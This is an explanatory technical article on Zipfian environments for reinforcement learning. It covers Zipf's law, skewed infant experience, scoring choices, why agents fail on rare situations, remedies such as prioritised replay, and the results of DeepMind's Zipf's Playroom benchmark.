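# Zipfian environments in reinforcement learning: testing agents on rare states, objects and tasks

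## Zipf's law and three ways to score the same agent

A Zipfian environment is a simulated world for training and testing reinforcement-learning agents in which a few situations are very common and most are rare, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its usual test worlds present different situations more or less equally often. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind built three Zipfian environments for their 2022 paper, *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*. In one of them, an agent that looked almost perfect when tested at the training frequencies succeeded less than 60% of the time on the ten rarest of fifty objects. How much that matters depends on how one scores an agent and on how skewed the world really is.

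### The formula and what the exponent does

The law carries the name of the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who popularised it in the 1930s and 1940s, though Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf’s law revisited*, credit Estoup with reporting it first. Take a long text, count how often each word occurs, and rank the words from commonest to rarest. The second word turns up roughly half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on down. In general form, the item of rank k has probability

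p(k) = k^(−α) / Z, where Z = 1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α).

N is the number of items, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent α sets the steepness. At α = 0 every item is equally likely, and each increase moves probability from the many rare items (the tail) to the few frequent ones (the head). For 50 items, drawn one at a time:

| α | Commonest item | Top five | Rarest ten | Average draws per appearance of item 50 |
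|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 50 |
| 1 | 22% | 51% | 4.9% | 225 |
| 2 | 62% | 90% | 0.3% | about 4,100 |
| 3 | 83% | 98.7% | 0.009% | about 150,000 |

Raising α from 1 to 3 makes the rarest object more than 600 times rarer, as the last column shows. The most common item is N^α times as frequent as the rarest, so adding items also widens the gap, even if α stays the same.

### How skewed is experience?

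*Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) gives an α of about 1 for words. "The" and "I" are much more common than "accordion" and "ravioli". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and α at exactly 1, the five most common words would make up about 20% of a text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary about 6%.

Real text only approximates Zipf's law. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot got a better fit by adding a constant of about 2.7 to each rank, which flattens the top of the curve. Piantadosi found systematic deviations even from this corrected version, and therefore calls language "near-Zipfian". Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tried three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and the most successful fitted somewhat over 40% of them. These deviations matter little to a benchmark designer,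 who needs a few common things and a great many rare ones, which language has.

The evidence on objects comes largely from head-mounted cameras worn by babies. For *Real-world visual statistics and infants’ first-learned object names*, Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017) collected video from eight infants aged about eight to ten months. They sampled one image every five seconds from 147 mealtimes, which gave 5,775 images, and paid four people per image to name the objects in view. The labellers named 745 types of object. Seven types, fewer than 1%, made up 33% of everything reported, while over three-quarters of the types appeared in 25 images or fewer. Tables, shirts, chairs and bowls were the most common. Counting synonyms such as "mug" and "cup" or "couch" and "sofa" as different types probably lengthens the tail a little, but it cannot account for a gap that size.

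Infants also see some faces far more often than others. Two or three people account for more than 80% of the images in which a young infant sees a face, according to the review *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018).

The mealtime study covered only eight infants, but later work found the same pattern in a larger sample and outside mealtimes. In *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic object detector over more than three million frames from 868 hours of home video of 31 children. An earlier conference paper on the same videos, *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus* (2025), reports a hand check of the detector on 100 frames. About 71% of its detections were right, and it found about 81% of the objects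 that were there. The detector looked only for things whose names children learn early, so the study leaves out the far end of the tail.

Pooling data from many children could produce a skew that no single child experiences. Kaplan and Yu (2025), in *Near-Zipfian Distribution is Prevalent in Infant Input*, tested this by recording 35 parent-child pairs at play with the same 27 toys. Each child's looking and touching concentrated on a few toys, so part of the skew comes from the child's own choices rather than from which objects are in the room. The concentration is real, but its exact shape is less certain. The average correlation of 0.98 with a fitted near-Zipfian curve is less impressive than it looks, because Kaplan and Yu ranked each child's toys by the same measurements that they then plotted against rank. Piantadosi had shown that this procedure yields a neatly falling curve even when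 every item is equally likely.

Frequency also depends on whether one counts what a learner sees or what it hears. In *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, Clerkin and Smith (2022) used a second set of mealtimes, from 14 infants, to compare how often 40 kinds of object were in view with how often anyone said their names. They found no significant correlation, so a learner can see an object often but rarely hear its name.

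Clerkin and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 2.44, but it can't be compared directly with α because it describes how quickly the number of object types falls as the count rises. The equivalent α is 1/(2.44 − 1), or about 0.7, and the fit covers only types with counts of 238 or more. With 50 items and α = 0.7, the five most common items would make up about 35% of the draws, and the ten rarest would still make up almost 9%. Chan and colleagues use exponents from 1 to 3 and describe them as within the range of many real-world ones. The word and mealtime data support a skewed test with an α somewhere near 1, but not an α of 2 or 3, which is better thought of as a stress test.

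### Agents and their benchmarks

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent. At each step, it observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and it sometimes receives a reward, which is a number. An episode is one complete run, such as a single attempt to fetch a named object. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute both. Many algorithms also store past steps in a replay buffer and sample from it for further training.

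Training pushes the policy towards a higher expected total reward, which is an average over the situations the environment supplies. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is still the typical objective and that two policies with the same average can behave very differently. The paper is about rare, high-reward attempts at a task, whereas a Zipfian environment has rare tasks, but an average hides both in the same way.

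This problem does not arise in most benchmarks. Programs that generate levels typically pick layouts, colours and objects uniformly at random. In benchmarks made up of many separate tasks, such as the Atari video games, researchers can give the agent equal practice on each. Hand-built games are probably less even, though Chan and colleagues doubt that they are nearly as skewed as natural experience. Researchers usually test the agent on the same mix of situations it trained on. This is harmless when the mix is even, but when it is skewed, each situation counts towards the score in proportion to its frequency, so rare situations barely affect it.

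### Three scores

Let s(k) be the agent's success rate in situation k. Three averages of the same numbers are then available:

- The training-weighted score is the sum of p(k) × s(k), the average success when situations come up as often as they did in training.
- The uniform score is the plain average of s(k) over all N situations.
- The rare score is the plain average over the rarest situations only. In the Zipfian benchmarks these are the rarest 20%, so ten objects out of 50.

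Suppose that α = 3, that each episode involves one of 50 objects, and that an agent either always succeeds with an object or always fails. Here are three such agents:

| Agent succeeds on | Training-weighted | Uniform | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| the five commonest objects only | 98.7% | 10% | 0% |
| the forty commonest objects only | 99.99% | 80% | 0% |
| everything except the five commonest | 1.3% | 90% | 100% |

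The agent in the top row can handle only a tenth of the objects in its world, yet its score on the usual measure is close to the maximum. Mastering 35 more objects would raise the score by 1.3 percentage points, and mastering the last ten would add another 0.009 percentage points. An ordinary test could not detect that last gain, because in 1,000 episodes run at the training frequencies, there is about a 91% chance that none of the ten rarest objects would appear.

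The middle row shows why a separate rare score is needed, since 80% on the uniform measure is respectable and doesn't reveal that the failures are all on rare objects. The bottom row shows that the uniform score can also obscure failures on common objects. Chan and colleagues report it partly to check that an agent still performs well in common situations, but it is a weak check, because an agent could fail at the five objects that make up nearly all of its experience and lose only ten points. Supporting a claim that an agent improved on rare cases without getting worse on common ones therefore requires the training-weighted score as well.

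The training-weighted score is the right forecast of an agent's performance if the agent will meet situations in use exactly as often as it did in training and every failure is equally serious. Effort spent on the tail is then mostly wasted. The other two scores are useful when either condition fails. Chan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which observes lane markings far more often than people, although mistakes about people are more serious. Frequencies can also change when a robot moves to a different house or job.

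*Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents built from language models, defines another version of the rare score, called "tail error". It measures how often the agent wrongly predicts what happens next, counted over visits to the less-visited half of its states. Because each visit counts equally, the more common states within that half have more weight. The frequencies also come from the agent's own trajectory, so an agent can change which states are rare by behaving differently. The Zipfian benchmarks avoid this by fixing the ranking in advance.

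### Rare is not the same as unseen

Rare situations lie inside the training distribution. Each has a small but nonzero p(k), so an agent given enough training has met it, perhaps many times. A low rare score therefore means that the agent did not learn from experience it had, or learned and then lost what it had learned. This is easy to confuse with a better-known weakness of machine-learning systems, which often do badly on inputs outside the training distribution. Training could never have shown them those inputs, so failure there is a failure to generalise.

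Whether an object is rare or entirely new to an agent depends on how long training lasts. At α = 3 the fiftieth object appears about once in 150,000 draws, so an agent trained for 10,000 single-object episodes has roughly a 94% chance of never having encountered it. A rare score therefore means little without the number of training episodes.

Liu, Miao and colleagues drew this distinction earlier for image recognition, in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019). They separated tail classes, which have a handful of training images each, from "open" classes, which have none. A classifier had to name images from the tail classes and recognise those from open classes as unfamiliar. For this they made ImageNet-LT, a deliberately imbalanced subset of the ImageNet photo collection. It has about 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes, with 1,280 images in the largest class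 and five in the smallest. The test set is balanced, with 50 images per class according to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020). Chan and colleagues present their environments as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of this benchmark.

Liu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of average can change a score. An ordinary neural network got 40.9% right on classes with more than 100 training images, 10.7% on the middle group, and 0.4% on classes with fewer than 20. Its overall accuracy on the balanced test was 20.9%. Weighting the three groups by their share of the training images gives an average of about 34%, because the smallest classes supply only 1.4% of the images. Lifted loss, one of the methods they compared for improving on these results, raised accuracy on the rarest group to 17.9% but lowered it on the most common group from 40.9% to 35.8%. Researchers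 still report the groups separately, as *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) does.

A classifier's designer has a large advantage over an agent's, because the training images are labeled and the designer can count the classes and show the rare ones more often. Chan and colleagues rule out the equivalent shortcut for their benchmarks. An agent may reweight its experience using things it can observe for itself, but nobody may tell it which situations are rare.

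## Why a reinforcement learner loses rare situations

An agent can meet a rare situation many times in training and still fail at it. At least four mechanisms can cause this. The first follows from the definition of the training objective. Researchers have measured the others or derived them in small models, but mostly without varying how common each situation was, so their role in Zipfian environments is partly conjecture.

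### A small share of every update

Training repeatedly nudges the network's weights along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. If J_k is the expected reward in situation k, the objective and its gradient are

J = p(1)J_1 + p(2)J_2 + … + p(N)J_N

∇J = p(1)∇J_1 + p(2)∇J_2 + … + p(N)∇J_N

Each situation therefore affects the weight updates in proportion to its frequency. With 50 objects and α = 3, failing completely on the fiftieth object lowers the objective as much as losing 0.0008 percentage points of success on the most common one. By this measure, a network short of capacity should lose success on the rare object in exchange for almost any gain on the common one.

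Based on frequency alone, an agent should learn common situations first and rare ones eventually. If each object had its own weights and the agent started out equally bad at all of them, its learning curve for the fiftieth most common object would be the same as for the most common, but 125,000 times slower. The same prediction applies equally to supervised learning, where the training data include the right answers.

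### Rarity multiplies with exploration

A reinforcement learner has to find the right answer for itself. Suppose a situation comes up in a fraction p of episodes, and on each visit the agent has a chance s of finding the reward. The agent then needs 1/(ps) episodes on average to get its first reward. With p = 0.0001 and s = 0.05, that is 200,000 episodes. A supervised learner is given the answer on its first visit, which takes 10,000 episodes on average. After 200,000 episodes, the reinforcement learner still has a 37% chance of having seen no reward, and it needs about 600,000 episodes to bring that chance down to 5%.

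An agent acting at random rarely succeeds at a long task. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a toy world called Blind Cliffwalk, in which the agent must choose the right one of two actions n times in a row and any mistake ends the episode. Random play succeeds with probability 2^(−n), or about once in 65,000 attempts for n = 16. If this task came up in one episode out of 10,000, the first success would take about 655 million episodes on average.

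The formula is exact only while s stays constant. An agent that has learned to pick up whatever object an instruction names may do well with a rare object from the start, because only the name is new. An agent that has become confident in a wrong habit will explore less, and s will fall. The handicap also shrinks when a guess is more likely to be right. Chan and colleagues found that a reinforcement learner and a supervised learner scored almost the same on rare objects when the task offered only two objects to choose between.

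Language-model training directly shows the lack of a signal before the first success. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes a common training method that compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average over all attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, the differences are zero, and so is the update. A small model, given 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics set, found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems. These problems are hard rather than rare, so the result concerns s, not p. The paper's proposed remedy is to show the model the opening of a human-written solution, which raises s without changing p.

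### Later training overwrites earlier learning

A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so an update that improves performance in one can worsen it in another. Researchers call this catastrophic interference. At α = 3, an agent goes through about 150,000 other episodes between one appearance of the fiftieth object and the next, and any of them may undo what it learned about that object.

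Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues looked for interference within single video games in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020). They trained an agent until its score stopped rising, copied its network, and trained the copy only from where the original got stuck. The copy could learn the later part of the game without damaging the original's play in the earlier part. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and few rewards, the original stalled at about 6,600 points and the copy reached up to 14,500. Across the Atari suite, the copies improved on the originals in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. Training the original for twice as long gained only 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network gained at most 7.4%.

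Fedus and colleagues conclude that interference is the only salient factor, noting that the stuck agent's replay buffer in Montezuma's Revenge already held experience from beyond the sticking point. But their experiment also changes how often the agent sees each state. The copy starts every episode at the frontier, so states that the original rarely reached become common. Doubling the original's training time makes up for only a little of that difference.

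In a cleaner second experiment, they divided games into stages by score, trained a network on one stage, and measured how its TD error changed on the others. TD (temporal-difference) error is the gap between a predicted value and the value implied by the next reward and prediction. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five stages increased the errors on all the others. In Pong, training on one stage generally reduced the errors elsewhere. Interference has therefore been measured in deep reinforcement learning, but its size depends on how much the situations have in common. It is reasonable to guess that interference gets worse as a situation gets rarer, but neither experiment tested this.

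A replay buffer should help by mixing old experience with new, but it has limited room and drops its oldest entries. In the standard Atari set-up that Schaul and colleagues used, the buffer kept the last million transitions (single steps, each with its reward and the state that followed) and replayed each one eight times on average. At that rate, only about one transition in 3,000 would leave without being replayed. The greater danger is that the network will forget a rare situation once the buffer no longer holds any examples of it. Chan and colleagues gave their replay-based agent a buffer of 100,000 entries. If each entry came from a separate episode with one object, drawn with α = 3, the buffer would contain no example of the fiftieth most common object about half the time. This is one argument for also giving agents a longer-lasting episodic memory.

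### Success brings more experience

This section has so far treated the agent's experience as given, but the agent's actions partly determine it. Chan and colleagues call the resulting unevenness agent-driven skew, as opposed to environment-driven skew, which exists whatever the agent does. They suspect that each makes the other worse. If one goal is rewarded more often, an agent may keep pursuing it and never learn when the others are rewarded. They did not test this idea separately.

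*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) gives the most exact account of how a reinforcement learner could lose rare situations. It analyses a tiny problem with two contexts and two actions, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing the action that matches the context. The policy has separate weights for each context and one shared weight, which favours the same action in both, so improving in one context tends to harm the other.

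Let J_1 and J_2 be the success rates in the two contexts, and write a_1 = J_1(1 − J_1) and a_2 = J_2(1 − J_2). With very small learning steps, the success rates change as follows:

rate of change of J_1 = 2a_1² − a_1a_2

rate of change of J_2 = 2a_2² − a_1a_2

J_2 falls while J_1 rises whenever a_1 is more than twice a_2, for example when the agent succeeds 20% of the time in the first context and 5% in the second. J_2 recovers only once the agent has nearly mastered the first context and a_1 has shrunk towards zero. By then J_2 may be so low that its own growth term, 2a_2², is tiny, and the overall score plateaus for a long time.

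Schaul and colleagues made the two contexts equally common. If the contexts instead have frequencies p_1 and p_2, the same derivation shows that J_2 falls whenever p_1a_1 is greater than 2p_2a_2. An agent that starts out equally good at both will therefore get worse at the rarer one if the other comes up more than twice as often. In a Zipfian distribution with α = 1, the most common item is exactly twice as common as the second, which puts the pair at this threshold. With α = 3, it is eight times as common.

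A supervised learner with the same network has the same conflict between contexts, and it too can get worse at the rare context at first, but it recovers much faster. The reinforcement learner's update is also multiplied by its current success rate, because it learns only from the correct actions it happens to take. If the common context is mastered and success in the rare one is 1%, the supervised learner improves about 100 times as fast. Schaul and colleagues show that the supervised learner has no plateaus when the contexts are equally common.

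In further simulations with eight contexts, the agent typically learned roughly three together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau was exponentially longer than the last. The problem disappeared when each context had its own network, or when the agent gathered its data by acting at random.

These results come from proofs and simulations of the toy problem. For deep reinforcement learning, Schaul and colleagues offer only an argument that many tasks have a similar structure, and they acknowledge that plateaus are often absent even in complex domains. Later work on language models has found the expected pattern. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved a steadily rising share of test problems at the first attempt, but after about 300 steps the share it could solve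 at least once in 256 attempts fell below that of the untrained model. Training concentrated on problems the model could already solve and made correct answers to others less likely. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems, and then on the same problems mixed with 256 easy ones. With the mixture, the model progressed faster on the hard problems at first but left more of them unsolved in the end.

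In both studies, the problems came up equally often but differed in how often the model succeeded on them at the start. The results support the idea that early success leads to more success, but neither study tested what happens when the environment is skewed too. In a Zipfian environment, the agent cannot make rare objects come up less often, but it can fail to learn from the episodes in which they appear.

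### Changing the frequencies in a simulator

One remedy is to make rare events happen more often in training and then correct for the higher frequency. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) developed this method in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* for events such as a failed network link or a gust of wind that tips over a robot. These events occur regardless of what the agent does and greatly affect its expected reward. In each state, the next state comes from a "rare event" distribution with a small probability ε, and otherwise from the normal distribution, which depends on the agent's action. The designer knows ε and can replace it with a larger probability, ε̂, in a simulator.

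The correction is called importance sampling. Each simulated transition gets a weight w equal to its true probability divided by its simulated probability:

- w = ε / ε̂ if the rare event happened
- w = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) if it did not

The algorithm then learns from the corrected TD error

w × (r + γV(x′)) − V(x)

where V(x) is the estimated value of the current state, r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An event that the simulator produces 500 times too often counts for one five-hundredth as much, so the average comes out right.

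Simulating rare events more often reduces the variance of the estimate, which is how much it fluctuates from sample to sample. Suppose rare events have a probability ε of 0.001. Estimating their contribution to within about 10% takes some 100,000 transitions with ordinary sampling, because only about 100 of those will be rare events. If the simulator makes the event happen half the time, about 100 transitions are enough. But if it produces rare events too often, the sample will contain too few normal transitions. The algorithm therefore adjusts the simulated probability ε̂ as it learns, so that rare events make up the same share of the samples as they contribute to the state's value.

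Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values when the algorithm stores a separate value for each state, and to the same estimates as ordinary TD learning when it uses a linear approximation. Both results apply to policy evaluation, working out how good a fixed policy is, but not to finding a better one. They argue less formally that the variance is lower. Nearly all the error in an ordinary estimate comes from the few rare transitions, so collecting more of them should reduce it while adding little error elsewhere.

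They tested the method on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A simple policy built a network of nine links with no spare routes and added capacity as traffic grew. Each link failed about once every four years, and any failure cut off part of the network and brought a large penalty. The task was to estimate the value of this policy over simulated ten-year periods. The new algorithm raised the daily chance of a failure to 0.155, equivalent to each link failing about once every 54 days. Its estimates settled quickly, while those from ordinary TD learning swung widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

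The paper gives the true daily chance that at least one link fails as 0.00896, but nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days give about 0.0062. The error is probably only in the text, since ordinary TD learning eventually reached the same answer. If the algorithm had used the larger number, it would have overstated the cost of failures by about 45%, so the method depends on the designer knowing ε accurately.

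An agent in a Zipfian environment lacks that knowledge. To use the approach, it would need to recognise which states are rare, know their true probabilities and be able to change them. Frank and colleagues expected that learning ε from data would be difficult in practice. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) extended the approach from evaluating policies to improving them. Their algorithm learns which events to generate more often, but it still needs a simulator whose probabilities it can change.

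Some methods handle rare events better even without such a simulator. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, for problems with a finite number of states, one form of TD learning needs far less data than averaging the outcomes of complete runs. This result also concerns prediction and does not cover deep networks.

### Prioritised replay

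Prioritised replay needs no control over the environment. The agent stores its experience as usual but trains more often on transitions with large TD errors, on the principle that there is more to learn from a surprise. Schaul and colleagues, in the replay paper, give each stored transition i a priority q_i and sample it with probability

P(i) = q_i^ω / (q_1^ω + q_2^ω + … + q_M^ω)

where M is the number of transitions in the buffer. The exponent ω controls how strongly priorities matter, and ω = 0 gives ordinary uniform replay. In one version, q_i is the size of the TD error plus a small constant, so that no transition's chance falls to zero. In the other, the buffer is ranked by error and q_i is 1 divided by the rank, which makes the replay probabilities themselves Zipfian, with exponent ω. New transitions enter with the highest priority so far, and each replay updates the priority to match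 the latest error.

Sampling in this way changes the average that the agent is learning. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each update by

w_i = (1 / (M × P(i)))^β

and divides by the largest such weight to keep the steps small. With β = 0 there is no correction. With β = 1 the correction is complete, and every stored transition counts equally on average, however often the agent replays it. Schaul and colleagues raise β gradually to 1 over the course of training.

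This correction also weakens the extra emphasis that prioritization can give rare situations. Apart from the size of its own error, a transition's average influence is proportional to q_i^(ω(1−β)). With their initial settings of ω = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a transition with ten times the priority gets about 2.3 times the influence. By the end of training it gets no extra influence, and the objective is again weighted by frequency. Chan and colleagues kept β at 0.6 in their replay-based agent, so some of the extra emphasis remained.

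Adding the method to a standard deep Q-learning agent raised its median score across 49 Atari games from 48% to 106% of the human level and improved the score in 41 of them. Schaul and colleagues also tried the method in a small supervised experiment on handwritten digits. They removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 and tested on a balanced set. Prioritised sampling, with no information about the imbalance, beat uniform sampling and came close to a version that gave the rare digits 100 times the weight. The result is encouraging, but they chose the learning rate using balanced validation data, which an agent in a skewed world would not have.

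Large TD errors and rarity are also different things, and they can come apart in several ways:

- An agent that expects to fail in a rare situation, and does fail, has a TD error near zero. Prioritised replay can amplify a rare success once it has happened, but it does nothing to bring about the first one.
- Random rewards produce large errors however often the agent sees them. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) argues for using explicit measures of uncertainty to separate such noise from what the agent can still learn.
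- Stored errors go out of date. If later training damages what the network knew about a rare situation, its priority stays low until the agent happens to replay it.

The scale of the skew is another obstacle. At α = 3, the most common of 50 objects fills 125,000 times as much of the buffer as the rarest. For the agent to replay both equally often, the rare object's transitions would need priorities about 300 million times as high with ω = 0.6, and 125,000 times as high even with ω = 1. This may be why Chan and colleagues found that increasing ω made little difference. Prioritised replay did help somewhat, as the rare score on one task fell from 0.44 to 0.36 without it.

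Researchers disagree about how prioritised replay affects interference. Schaul and colleagues suggest in the ray interference paper that a suitable form of it could rebalance an agent's data. Fedus and colleagues found that a prioritised agent playing Montezuma's Revenge alternated between training mostly on one stage and training mostly on another, although the usual advice for preventing interference is to mix the stages. They add that uniform replay can also drift in this way. Prioritised replay remains in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts its formulas to language models.

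### When the skew is hidden

A designer who knows how often each task comes up can use a much simpler fix, which is to divide each task's contribution to the training objective by its frequency. This turns the objective into the uniform score and, in principle, completely removes the first mechanism. But with 50 objects and α = 3, an episode with the rarest object would get a weight of about 3,000 and one with the most common object a weight of 0.024, so a few rare episodes would cause very large changes to the network. Reweighting also doesn't help the agent get a first reward. A designer who controls the simulator can avoid both problems by presenting every task equally often.

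Both fixes rely on labels that identify each situation, which the Zipfian benchmarks don't allow and a real-world agent would seldom get. A household robot receives camera images without a label marking today's situation as number 47 of 50. To provide such labels, someone would first have to decide what counts as a situation. Fedus and colleagues faced this problem within single games and used the game score as a rough substitute for task labels.

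Experience can also be skewed within a label, and reweighting the labels does not correct this. Suppose a robot practises fetching cups as often as plates, but nearly all the cups are on the table. The robot may still fail to fetch a cup from a high shelf, and the balanced task frequencies will hide this weakness. Machine-learning researchers call this problem hidden stratification. It has caused serious errors in medical imaging, where a rare form of a disease can share a label with a common one.

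Chan and colleagues suggest signals that an agent can observe for itself, such as TD errors and clusters in its internal representations. But an agent that has not yet learned to distinguish a rare object from a common one may put both in the same cluster, and then it cannot detect that the rare one needs more practice.

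## Zipf's Playroom: fifty objects in a 3D room

Zipf's Playroom is a simulated room in which an agent follows short written instructions about everyday objects. Some of the 50 objects are far more common than others, and the agent must learn from reward which name goes with which object. Chan and colleagues built the room in Unity, a commercial game engine, and modelled the uneven object frequencies on what infants see. The agent receives the instruction and a 96 × 72 pixel colour image from its own viewpoint. It chooses one of 46 actions, such as moving, turning or grabbing, 7.5 times per simulated second.

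### The lifting task

In each lifting episode, the room contains three objects and the agent receives the name of one. Lifting any object ends the episode, with a reward of 1 for the named object and 0 for the others. The agent and the objects start in random positions, so memorising locations doesn't help. An agent that lifted a random object every episode would succeed a third of the time.

In training, the environment draws the three objects from a Zipfian distribution with α = 3 and then picks one of the three as the target, each with equal probability. The draws are without replacement, so the three objects must all be different. This softens the skew, because the most common object cannot fill the room by itself. The figures below are calculations from these rules, not published results:

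| | One object per episode | Three different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest object is the target | 83% of episodes | 33% |
| One of the five commonest is the target | 98.7% | 92% |
| Any of the ten rarest appears | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 607 |
| Any of the ten rarest is the target | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,820 |
| Fiftieth object is the target | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

The figures in the right-hand column hold only if the drawn objects are all different. Chan and colleagues describe the draws as both independent and without replacement, which cannot both be literally true. Another experiment in the same paper allowed duplicates. If the lifting task did too, the agent would be asked for one of the ten rarest objects only about once in 11,000 episodes.

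Even so, the agent would have met the rare objects. Training ran for 400,000 updates, and each update used at least one stretch of 128 steps. If an episode takes around 50 actions, that makes at least a million episodes. A million episodes would include about 560 requests for the ten rarest objects if the three objects always differ, or about 90 if they can repeat.

### The putting task

The putting task adds a destination. The room again contains three small objects, and the instruction might be to put a duck on a bed. The agent earns the reward only if both the object and the destination are right. The paper's text describes the destinations as a red box and a blue box, but its illustration and software level names refer to a bed and a tray. Choosing an object and a destination at random would be right one time in six.

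The agent trains on three tasks at once:

- lifting, with all 50 objects drawn at α = 2
- putting an object near the destination, with the ten commonest objects only
- putting an object on the destination, again with the ten commonest only

The agent is then tested on putting tasks with all 50 objects, or with only the ten rarest. It has never had to put 40 of the 50 objects anywhere. To succeed with those 40, it must combine a name it learned through lifting with a skill it learned on other objects. Researchers call this compositional or systematic generalisation.

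The putting task's rare score therefore reflects two difficulties, because the agent has experience with the rare objects but not with putting them on a bed. The milder exponent also makes the names easier to learn. By calculation, about one lifting episode in 160 has one of the ten rarest objects as its target at α = 2, compared with one in 1,820 at α = 3.

### The agents and the protocol

Chan and colleagues tested three reinforcement-learning algorithms. IMPALA is an actor-critic method, which trains a policy with the help of a value function. Many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel and send it to a central learner. V-MPO also trains a policy directly but uses a different update rule. R2D2 is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. It trains on stored experience, using prioritised replay.

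All three agents have the same broad design. An encoder turns the image and the words into numbers, a memory core combines them over time, and output layers choose the action. The memory core is normally an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running summary from one step to the next.

The researchers tuned each agent's settings by hand, using only its score on the skewed training distribution. This is a strength of the protocol, because scores on the rare objects would mean less if the settings had been tuned to raise them. They trained three copies of each agent from different random starting points. Each published score is the median copy's median score between 300,000 and 400,000 updates, when learning had largely levelled off. Each evaluation ran for 1,000 episodes.

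The published margins of error can understate how much the runs varied. They are median absolute deviations, which with three runs equal the distance from the middle result to the closer of the other two. IMPALA's 0.59 ± 0.02 on rare lifting therefore means that two of the three runs were within about 0.02 of each other, but the third could have been much further away. Chan and colleagues warn that the experiments have too little statistical power for fine comparisons between the baseline algorithms.

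### What the scores show

| Agent | Lifting, training | Lifting, uniform | Lifting, rare | Putting, uniform | Putting, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with LSTM | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| V-MPO | 0.970 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| R2D2 | 1.000 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| IMPALA + image reconstruction | 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| IMPALA + image and language reconstruction | 0.999 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
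| IMPALA + BYOL | 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| IMPALA, no memory | not given | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IMPALA with transformer | 0.999 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| IMPALA with transformer + both reconstructions | 0.999 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

IMPALA fails about one lifting episode in 1,000 at the training frequencies and about four in ten when all the objects are rare. Chan and colleagues describe performance in rare situations as in many cases barely above chance. That fits V-MPO's 0.40 on lifting, where chance is one in three, but IMPALA's 0.59 is well above chance. An agent would score 0.59 if it knew 38% of the rare objects and guessed at the rest. On putting, where guessing succeeds one time in six, the same adjustment turns IMPALA's 0.49 into 39%. Adjusted for guessing, IMPALA therefore does about equally well on both tasks with rare objects, although its raw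 score is ten points lower on putting.

The three lifting tests also differ in which other objects are in the room. In training, a rare target usually appears beside the two most common objects. An agent that recognises those two can lift the third, even if it has never learned the rare name. In the uniform test, the other two objects are often unfamiliar too, and in the rare test they always are, so the agent can no longer find the target by elimination.

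The scores suggest that something like this happened. By calculation, an agent that had mastered the ten most common objects and guessed at the other 40 would score 0.47 on the uniform test. It would score about 0.985 in training, where those 40 objects are the target in 2.2% of episodes. The transformer agent scored 0.46 on the uniform test but 0.999 in training. Elimination would explain the difference, and so would duplicate objects, which would make rare targets less frequent in training and guessing easier. If elimination is the explanation, the training-weighted score was misleading because it gave rare objects little weight and tested them alongside objects that made them unusually easy to identify.

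### How much of the shortfall comes from skew?

To measure the effect of skew, one would train the same agent on the same task with uniform sampling (α = 0). Chan and colleagues write that even their best agents remain well below what uniform training achieves, but their results tables include no uniformly trained agent.

The closest substitute is an earlier study of a similar Unity room, by a team that included two of the same researchers. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to lift every object in a set but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray, without skewing the frequencies. The agent then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time, with three small objects in the room, as in the Playroom. By comparison, the Playroom's results of 0.62 and 0.49 suggest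 that skew greatly reduces performance.

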